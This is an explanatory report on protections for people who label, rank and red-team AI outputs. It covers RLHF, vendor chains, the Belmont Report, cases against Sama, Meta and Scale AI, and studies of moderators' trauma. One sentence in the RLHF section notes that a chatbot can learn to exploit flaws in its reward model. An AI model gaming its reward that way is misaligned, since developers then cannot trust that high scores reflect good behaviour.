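# Human subjects protections for people who give feedback to AI systems

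## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and what are human subjects protections?

Human subjects protections are the rules and review procedures that govern research on living people. Governments and scientists developed them after the Second World War, in response to medical experiments that had harmed or killed people who never agreed to take part. They now also cover much low-risk research, including surveys and psychology experiments.

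AI developers also depend on people in ways the drafters of those rules did not have in mind. A company that builds a chatbot trains and tests it using the judgments of people who label text and images, compare the chatbot's answers and try to make it misbehave. A feedback worker is someone paid to label, rank, write, correct or attack the material or outputs of an AI system. Other people do much the same things unpaid, as volunteers or customers.

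### Four kinds of people

An annotator labels, rates or ranks content or model outputs. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, described one such task to the news agency AFP. The annotator opens a photograph of a crime scene, zooms in on a dead person's wounds and outlines them, so that an AI system can learn to write autopsy reports. Other annotation is far less grim. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, Kirn Gill II explained that he ranks two pages of Google search results side by side for the vendor Telus. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge that recruit experts, including lawyers, bankers and programmers, to train models for AI companies. Content moderators,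 who review users' posts for removal from a platform, do closely related work, and researchers have studied them for longer.

A red-teamer tries to make an AI system produce harmful output so that the developer can find and fix the fault. The name comes from US military exercises in which some soldiers played the Soviet, or "red", enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The same people then judged how harmful the chatbot's answers were. Red-teamers can also be salaried staff or outside experts, like the roughly 50 whom OpenAI consulted before it released GPT-4. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, red-teamed AI systems over a weekend at the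 hacking conference DEF CON.

Interactive-training participants are people whose conversation, corrections or demonstrations an AI system learns from directly. In one experiment, researchers paired crowdworkers and asked one to recommend a film to the other. They studied which ways of recommending worked and used what they learned to train dialogue systems. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe a less open commercial version, in which human workers secretly carry out services that customers believe are automated. The workers' replies become training data for the system they are impersonating. The customers presumably don't know that they are supplying training data too.

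Ordinary users also give feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the usual interfaces, in which a user picks the better of two chatbot answers or clicks an up or down arrow next to one. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback and bug reports, as well as data that users have explicitly allowed the company to use.

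A single model can draw on several of these groups. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 4's training data came partly from data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in.

### How one comparison changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a public collection of people's feedback on many chatbots. In the example, a person asked two language models whether they knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

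The developer stores the choice as a record of the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A large collection of these records is called preference data. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to which answer was better before training.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single score. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

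$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

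Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to favour answers that score well. The algorithm also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

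People also write example answers for the chatbot to imitate, typically before any of this begins. But good answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer. Choosing between two answers is often much easier, so developers ask for many comparisons. A basic record of a comparison contains nothing about the person who made it.

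### The chain from AI company to worker

The company that trains the model rarely employs the people who make these choices and instead contracts with a vendor. Some vendors are outsourcing firms, such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run crowdwork platforms, where many remote workers take on work by the task or project. Silva mapped these arrangements in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries between them, and Amazon alone apparently uses 18. Silva had only public sources, so the real number is probably higher. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

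The chain of contractors can be longer than this. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, employs about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to The Nation (2025). AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that at least seven staffing firms supply more workers to GlobalLogic. A person can therefore help improve a Google product on a GlobalLogic project while working for a third company.

Responsibility for the worker tends to get lost between the AI company and the vendor, the first link in the chain. Silva reports that when data workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employer and pointed to the vendor. Yet the AI company decides much of what shapes the job, including the price, the deadline and whether the contract continues. A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. In 2024 Google ended a contract that brought in roughly 30% of Appen's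 revenue, a year after US workers on the project, whom Google did not count as its own, had won a raise. Google said it did so for efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove otherwise.

Crowdwork platforms often treat workers as independent contractors, in which case nobody in the chain accepts the role of employer. Scale AI defended this arrangement in its reply to Silva, saying that people on its Remotasks platform choose when and how much they work and that safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

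AI companies pass some obligations on to their vendors. In the 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic commits to working only with platforms that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards", which it writes into procurement contracts. These contracts give Anthropic leverage over vendors, but it is much less clear how they help workers, who are not ordinarily parties to them and may never see them. Gillespie and colleagues argue that red-teaming work becomes harder to trace and protect once a company hands it out piecemeal to a scattered global workforce. Non-disclosure agreements also routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking redress, according to *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a study by GIZ, the German development agency.

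### Where human subjects protections came from

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of medical research, while private patients got most of the benefit. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and the trials of those doctors after the war produced the Nuremberg Code, the prototype for many later codes of research ethics. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study watched the disease run its course in poor, rural Black men. They withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, to avoid interrupting the study.

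In July 1974 the National Research Act created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. The commission wrote the Belmont Report, dated April 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes in full as *Read the Belmont Report*. It sets out three principles, each with a practical requirement.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent. Researchers must explain the study and its risks, make sure people understand them, and let people refuse or withdraw at any time. The commissioners ruled out threats and "undue influence", which includes offering someone an excessive reward to take part.

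Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and maximize the balance of benefit over risk. Researchers must systematically assess risks, including psychological ones, and limit them to what the study requires. They must also consider whether the study needs human subjects at all.

Justice concerns who carries the burden of research. Researchers should not pick people because they are easy to reach or manipulate, and the commissioners named the economically disadvantaged among the groups at risk of this.

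In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board, or IRB, applies these principles to individual studies. Researchers submit their plan before they recruit anyone. The members weigh the risks against the expected benefits, review the consent form and how participants will be chosen, and can demand changes or reject the study. Low-risk research can qualify for an exemption from most of the requirements, but Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) stress in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that researchers cannot simply declare their own work exempt. The federal regulation that sets these requirements, known as the Common Rule, binds institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it. According to HHS, the Belmont principles remain the basis of the human subjects regulations.

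### How labour law differs

Labour law governs a different relationship, between a worker and whoever pays them. It protects workers mainly through minimum wages, workplace safety rules, compensation for injury and the right to organise, and in many countries most of these protections apply only to employees. AWU-CWA and TechEquity note that independent contractors in the United States lack basic rights to a minimum wage, overtime pay and workers' compensation insurance.

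A new treaty makes workers' protections somewhat less dependent on employment status. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8. It covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Some of its protections, including collective bargaining and a safe and healthy working environment, apply whatever the worker's status, but the minimum wage guarantee applies only to employees. For freelancers who label disturbing images, the safety provision may matter most.

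The convention also addresses the long chain of contractors. Platforms cannot avoid it by using intermediaries, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* explains, and governments must define what each company in the chain is responsible for. But the convention needs two ratifications to enter into force, as the labour lawyer Jeffrey Vogt points out. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, and the United States voted against it.

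Research ethics and labour law can conflict even where both apply. An IRB reviews a study before it begins and can decide that nobody should do the task. An employer generally needs no such approval to offer a lawful job, however unpleasant. IRB members may object that a payment is high enough to cloud people's judgment about the risk, whereas a labour inspector checks whether it is too low. Research participants also have the right to stop partway through, while workers who stop are usually no longer paid.

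### The same task under three descriptions

The person who preferred GPT-4's answer about the South African president was a research participant. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reproduces the study's consent form, on which participants confirmed that they were adults and had read the information provided. They could complain to a named researcher, who promised to reply within ten working days, and then to the chair of the University of Oxford's research ethics committee. Part of that committee had approved the study in advance.

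A rater at a vendor who picks the better of two chatbot answers is doing a job and has whatever protection the contract and local labour law provide. A customer who makes the same choice in a chat window appears to be neither a worker nor a research participant. A freelancer on a crowdwork platform can be in nearly the same position as the customer. The platform does not regard the freelancer as an employee, and a private company improving its product without federal money may have no duty to treat anyone as a research subject.

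Kaushik and colleagues trace the confusion to the medical origins of the rules. The drafters worked hard to separate medical research from medical treatment, but gave little thought to distinguishing research staff from research subjects, because in a hospital it is rarely unclear who is which. In machine learning, the same crowdworker can be both, sometimes within one study. The Belmont Report contains a general rule that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed, but the commissioners wrote it for research mixed with therapy, and it is not obvious how far it applies to research mixed with employment.

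Some universities treat every crowdworker in machine learning research as a human subject, while others hold that crowdworkers rarely are. If an annotator's job is to outline wounds in crime-scene photographs, the first view requires a committee to consider beforehand whether the risk is acceptable. Under the second view, whether anyone has to consider that risk depends on whether the vendor owes the annotator a duty of safety.

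## Which cases of harm and complaint are on record?

The best-known cases come from Kenya, where outsourcing firms label data and moderate posts for American companies, and from California, where workers have sued the data company Scale AI. The evidence ranges from contracts and payslips to allegations untested in court.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. To train a detector that could filter out such text, OpenAI needed labelled examples. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a Time magazine article based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and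 interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to the detector, which it later built into ChatGPT.

Around three dozen people worked on the project, in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, bestiality, torture or suicide in graphic detail. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three of the workers said that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. A worker would have about two minutes for each passage at 250 per shift, and nearly eight at 70.

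The work also required close reading. One employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence if it began with a rape but the victim later appeared to take part willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had read a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a young child, and kept seeing it afterwards. Sama's employees were entitled to counselling, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be more productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. A Sama spokesperson replied that employees could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups.

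These accounts are partly compatible, since a company can have therapists on call and still set targets that leave workers little time to see them. OpenAI said it had set no targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. That wording suggests OpenAI relied on Sama's assurances without checking them.

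OpenAI contracted to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. According to Perrigo, the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74, without saying which jobs paid the higher amounts. Even on Sama's figures, the lowest-paid workers took home less than an eighth of the contract rate. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders.

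A junior labeller earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Moving to harmless material would have cut that person's income before commission by more than a quarter.

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting images for OpenAI, for a separate project. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. Perrigo saw a billing document that listed some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it stopped the pilot and gave notice on all other OpenAI projects once its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them, so it could not confirm what they showed.

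Sama delivered its last batch of labelled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Four workers said managers had blamed the early end on a Time investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on February 14. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The image pilot also took place in February, so the documents don't show whether it or the investigation mattered more.

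Human resources staff told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. The workers answered that the job was how they provided for their families, one of them recalled. Most of them moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. Taking dangerous tasks away to protect feedback workers can therefore also harm them financially.

The pay figures are about as reliable as any in this field because contracts and payslips support them. The evidence of psychological harm is much weaker. It consists of what four anonymous people, out of roughly 36, told the journalist, Perrigo, who does not report that a clinician examined any of them.

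### The Kenyan moderators' litigation against Meta

Medical evidence does exist for another group of Sama's workers. They moderated Facebook posts rather than labeling data for a chatbot, but much of the material was similar.

Sama's moderators watched videos of executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Time's February 2022 investigation. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university science teacher who began to see his friends' faces in the shadows a few weeks into the job. In January 2023 Sama announced it would not renew its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, and about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

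Moderators sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and its contractors. In 2023 Kenya's High Court ordered the companies to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court orders companies incl. Meta to provide proper medical, psychiatric and psychological* (2023). The order did not decide who was liable, and the lawsuit was still ongoing at the end of 2024.

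On December 4, 2024, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports with the employment court in Nairobi. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Dr Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the other conditions as generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. The news summary *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* puts the share with severe PTSD symptoms at 81%.

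Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he wrote that many were still in "a precarious emotional state".

This is the strongest medical evidence in any of the cases, though it comes from a doctor supporting one side of a lawsuit. The Citizen reports that he examined 140 people, so it seems nearly everyone he saw received a diagnosis. Moderators who felt well had little reason to come forward. An examination a year later also cannot easily separate the effects of the videos from those of job loss or earlier trauma.

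But selection probably doesn't explain the whole result. About 200 people lost their jobs when the contract ended, and others had presumably left since 2019, when the moderators in the case began work. Unless turnover was very high, 140 people with diagnoses would be a large share of the workforce even if all the other moderators were healthy.

Meta has said that it requires its outsourcing partners to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". According to Silva, it has also denied in court that it employed such workers. Whether it did was still in dispute in November 2026, when the human rights organisation The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) describes the litigation as a test of whether Meta can distance itself from the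 moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them.

In another suit, 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or just under $30 million, from Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that a worker identified only as MAE accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not comply. The Standard has examined affidavits, internal emails and confidentiality agreements from 30 former workers. The emails could be especially useful because they were written at the time of the work, so they do not depend on anyone's memory.

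### Schuster v. Scale AI

In the United States, the main case about psychological harm from AI training concerns Outlier, a platform on which Scale AI hires freelancers. Six of them filed a proposed class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, on January 17, 2025, in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case number 4:25-cv-00620). Clarkson Law Firm represented them in the suit, which named Scale AI, Outlier and Smart Ecosystem as defendants (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*).

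Sama's labellers read what others had written, while the Schuster plaintiffs say they also had to produce disturbing material themselves. *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit Over Allegedly 'Constant' Exposure*, from the legal news site ClassAction.org, summarises their complaint. One Texas plaintiff says she had to find an image for the risk category "Sex Related Crimes" and write a prompt to go with it. She says she found a picture of a woman whose arms were tied with rope, and that her instructions were to ask the AI questions such as how to hurt the woman. She says she also had to mark graphic prompts and images as safe or unsafe.

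Another plaintiff says she answered questions from real people, including some who wanted to kill themselves. If so, her work resembled staffing a crisis line more than labelling data.

The plaintiffs report nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety, PTSD, and difficulty at work and in their relationships. They say the companies did not warn them during hiring how distressing the work would be. They also say the companies advertised access to a therapist but ignored people who asked for help, and retaliated against some who raised concerns. They want to represent thousands of other contractors who did similar tasks.

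Their legal claims are negligence and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. Workforce Bulletin, a blog by the employment law firm Epstein Becker & Green, points out two less familiar ideas in the complaint, moral injury and "institutional betrayal". Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow when people act against their deeply held values. It fits this case better than it would fit Sama's, because these plaintiffs object partly to what they had to write. Institutional betrayal is an employer's failure to prevent highly distressing situations or to respond to them properly.

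An employee hurt at work can usually claim workers' compensation without proving that the employer was at fault. The plaintiffs are independent contractors, so they have to show that the companies were negligent.

Scale declined to comment to AFP on ongoing court cases but acknowledged that some of its work involves sensitive content. The company said it always warns workers about such content in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous support hotline. Its claim about warnings contradicts the plaintiffs' account. Scale's records should show who is right, since they should contain the notices workers saw before each task. Whether workers are really free to stop a task is harder to assess, because it depends on whether those who stop lose pay or future work.

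Published accounts of the case report no ruling on whether the allegations are true. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by the law firm King & Siegel, covers the settlement of separate wage claims against Scale. It mentions the suit over disturbing prompts but gives no outcome.

Cases like this can easily end without a finding. In a comparable suit that TikTok content moderators brought in the same federal district, no court decided whether the videos had harmed either of two moderators. Judge Vince Chhabria sent one to arbitration, a private process outside the courts, because she had signed an arbitration agreement with the vendor Telus (Courthouse News, *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms*). The other, Reece Young, settled with TikTok on undisclosed terms in August 2025, and the judge dismissed the suit (Bloomberg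 Law, *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator*, 2025).

### The Data Labelers Association

In Kenya, some workers have organised as well as gone to court. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The association campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements.

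Asia used to spend eight hours a day watching pornography and annotating every frame for a company that labels data for AI. He then took a second job operating AI "sex bots", exchanging sexual messages with lonely people who he suspected were in the United States. An algorithm assigned his personas, and he had to switch quickly between posing as a woman with men and as a man with women. This second job appears to be an intimate version of the services AWU-CWA and TechEquity described, in which people secretly do work that is presented as AI.

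Koebler reports that after months of this, Asia developed insomnia and PTSD and had trouble having sex. Asia said he no longer responded to seeing someone naked and that this had damaged his marriage. A standard trauma questionnaire would probably detect only some of these effects. He eventually stopped working for AI companies and has published his testimony, *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*.

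Asia's account is detailed, and he gave it under his own name, which Sama's labellers did not feel able to do. But he did both jobs over the same period and slept badly, so even he may not be able to tell which job harmed him. He is also an officer of a campaigning organisation, so he has an interest in how the public sees the industry.

Nearly everyone Koebler spoke to in Nairobi had worked as a data labeller or moderator or knew someone who had. His Uber driver also labelled data. Many other people might therefore have experiences to report.

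### Complaints about personal data

Data breaches can harm feedback workers, as disturbing content can. Mercor, the broker for expert trainers, faced at least seven class actions by April 2026. They followed a breach at a third party that exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws in how it collected and shared their data and monitored them. The OECD's entry is an AI-generated summary, but the Wall Street Journal also covered the suits in Bindley's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026).

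The allegations of lawbreaking, like those against Scale, are untested. But the case shows that well-qualified workers are also at risk, since the risk came from the records a company kept about them, not from the content of their tasks. Before anyone takes part in a study, a research ethics committee would normally ask how the study will store such records. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* describes similar complaints against Scale by the privacy group noyb, and Scale's reply that it discloses its practices and obtains consent.

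### How the cases came to light

OpenAI, Sama and Scale all accept that workers handled disturbing material. They disagree with the workers about how much there was and whether they could, in practice, refuse it or get help. Records of how many people asked for counselling, how long they waited and what happened to those who turned tasks down would be much more informative than a list of the support a company offers, which cannot resolve the disagreement. Companies hold most of these records.

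The Kenyan workers also depended on contracts they had no say in. When Sama left OpenAI's project, and later Facebook's, its employees lost income or jobs. The same thing happened on a larger scale in April 2026, when Meta ended a major contract and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work, and that one of its executives said client programmes routinely change in this industry. Workers who know they could lose their jobs when a contract ends have a reason not to complain about the material.

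All these cases became public because somebody leaked documents, spoke to a journalist, joined an organisation or sued. Reporters look for serious harm, and lawyers for clients with strong claims. Clarkson Law Firm, for example, says on its web page *AI Taskers and Trainers Class Action Lawsuit* that it represents the AI boom's "hidden workforce". The people who come forward are therefore likely to be worse off than the typical feedback worker. The six Schuster plaintiffs say that thousands of others did similar work, and nobody knows how many of them were unaffected.

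Sama's labellers spoke to Perrigo only anonymously, because they feared for their livelihoods. Non-disclosure agreements, arbitration and confidential settlements also keep complaints from becoming public. Regulators have not made up for this lack of information. Gazetteer SF reported that in May 2025 the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale. The known cases may thus be worse than the average worker's experience and still represent only a small part of the harm.

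The cases on record show that companies have given people this work and, in Sama's case, on what terms. They cannot show how often workers are injured, because that requires also examining workers who never complained and, ideally, similar people who did other jobs.

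## What does labelling disturbing material do to people?

Some psychologists have studied workers who never sued anyone or spoke to a reporter. There isn't much of this research, and most of it concerns content moderators. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) describes only a few very recent studies of reviewers' wellbeing and little agreement on what to measure, even though companies reportedly pay a single contractor up to $500 million a year for content review.

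Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, point out that much research on moderators stays inside companies, and that publishing findings about employees' mental health could invite lawsuits. Fear of liability may be one reason companies don't publish this research.

### How other people's suffering can cause trauma

A person who survives an attack learns to connect fear with whatever was there at the time, such as a sound or a place. Later, these cues can set off intrusive memories, flashbacks and a racing heart, and the person starts to avoid the cues. These are typical symptoms of PTSD.

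*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains how something similar can happen to people who were never in danger. Humans also learn fear by watching what happens to others, which psychologists call social fear learning. It involves the amygdala, a part of the brain that is also important when people learn fear directly. Someone who sees a serious crash on television may begin to avoid that junction, which is useful if the junction is dangerous. A moderator who watches hundreds of assaults keeps learning to be afraid, but has no particular place to avoid.

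Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. Some people also change how they see themselves and the world, for example by concluding that most people cannot be trusted. Spence and DeMarco report that moderators Spence interviewed for an earlier study described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep, cynicism and detachment.

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, requires a qualifying traumatic event for a diagnosis of PTSD, but the patient need not have been present at it. "Repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events also counts, as when police officers repeatedly encounter details of child abuse. Exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures counts only if it is work-related. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) also notes this condition.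 The condition presumably exists because some jobs require people to keep looking at material that anyone else could switch off. Without it, many people who watched a disaster on the news might qualify.

An annotator who outlines wounds in crime-scene photographs can therefore meet this part of the definition. Someone who reads descriptions of child abuse all day, as Sama's labellers did, plausibly can too, since the criterion refers to "details" and police officers also encounter those in words. But the underlying events must involve death, serious injury or sexual violence, so a person who labels racist insults would usually fall outside the definition, even if the work made them depressed.

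Most people who meet this criterion do not become ill. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that about 4% of people who experience potentially traumatic events develop PTSD. They add that fear learned by observation leads to lasting illness less often than direct physical danger does.

### Two studies of moderators from the University of Washington

The most careful measurements so far come from Gauthier and colleagues, who collected data between June 2021 and August 2024. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design, analysis or publication.

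Their first study surveyed 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, whom they reached through contractors affiliated with a large technology company. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two thirds had reviewed physical or sexual abuse of children. Over the previous two weeks, the moderators reported an average of 13 intrusive memories of their work.

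On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable major depression. More than two thirds had moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems, and 18.3% drank at hazardous levels.

The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8%, which it describes at one point as about half the sample. The 25.9% and 47.8% rates count the same 43 people, first as a share of all 166 moderators and then as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma. The lower rate is the right one for moderators as a group, but even that may include people whose trauma had nothing to do with work, because the questionnaire covers traumatic events over a whole lifetime.

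The second study compared moderators in the Seattle area with data labellers and technology support workers. Trained interviewers assessed everyone for mental disorders, and licensed psychologists supervised the ratings. The moderators and the comparison group had similar incomes, ages, education and working hours. Only 19 of the 45 participants were moderators.

| Result | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support workers (26) |
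|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 (26.3%) | 4 (15.4%) |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 (5.3%) | 0 |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 8 (42.1%) | 8 (30.8%) |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 (15.8%) | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 (57.9%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 17 (89.5%) | 13 (50.0%) |
| Hazardous drinking | 2 (10.5%) | 10 (38.5%) |

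The study had 19 moderators, so each person accounts for more than five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of PTSD is about 0.1% to 26% based on the single diagnosis, and about 9% to 51% based on the five questionnaire cases. The study therefore can't establish how common PTSD is among American moderators.

It does show how much the result depends on the method. The questionnaire flagged five moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. If questionnaires overcount to a similar degree elsewhere, a clinician would diagnose PTSD in far fewer than 25.9% of the international moderators. The gap also undermines the paper's comparison with the general population, in which at most 8.4% of people have PTSD in a given year. Figures like that usually come from diagnostic interviews, so they should be compared with the 5.3% diagnosed by interview.

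The largest effect in the study is in interviewers' ratings of PTSD symptom severity. The groups differed by 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.50), and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. But the moderators averaged only 5.6 points out of 80, compared with 0.04 in the comparison group. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, who included all 19 moderators but just one of the 26 people in the comparison group. The other 25 appear to have been counted as zeros. On the questionnaire, which everyone could answer, the groups did not differ significantly in PTSD severity.

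Depression shows a similar pattern. Interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as moderately worse (d = 0.61), while the questionnaire found no significant difference. According to the paper, moderators were 8.22 times as likely to have a current mood disorder. Three moderators had one and nobody in the comparison group did, so the ratio must depend on some statistical adjustment for the zero. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07.

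Moderators were also 2.15 times as likely to have had major depression in the past. This result is based on more cases, but some of those episodes may have come before the job. Moderators' physical symptoms are perhaps the clearest sign that they were unwell at the time (d = 0.79). The comparison group, however, had more drinking problems (d = 0.72).

Three months later, interviewers still rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe (d = 1.21) and again diagnosed one moderator with PTSD. Moderators also reported more intrusive memories of work (d = 0.77) and more problematic cannabis use. The differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer statistically significant, but with about 40 people left, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

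### Which workers had the worst symptoms

Gauthier and colleagues also looked for factors associated with worse symptoms. In both studies, people with more negative thoughts about themselves, such as "I'm a loser", had more PTSD and depression symptoms, with standardised coefficients from 0.39 to 0.74. A coefficient of 0.5 means that someone one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored half a standard deviation higher on symptoms. Current stress (0.27 to 0.55) and avoidant coping, such as denial or using alcohol or drugs to get by (0.30 to 0.34), were usually associated with worse symptoms too. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellness seriously were less depressed (−0.16 to −0.32).

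The number of hours people spent on distressing material each day did not predict their symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that how the work is organised matters as well as the amount of exposure. That is plausible, but few participants spent much more than four hours a day on such material, perhaps because employers had capped it. Because almost everyone had similar exposure, the study provides little evidence about how the amount of exposure affects symptoms.

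The strongest predictors are also hard to separate from the illness, since thinking "I'm a loser" is close to a symptom of depression. In the American group, negative thoughts at the start predicted PTSD and depression three months later, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.68. Avoidant coping also predicted both. But these models do not seem to adjust for how ill people already were, so they may mostly show that people who were unwell at the first interview were still unwell at the second. None of the workplace measures predicted symptoms at three months. The paper does not give employers good evidence for teaching moderators positive thinking.

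### What the Spence surveys measured

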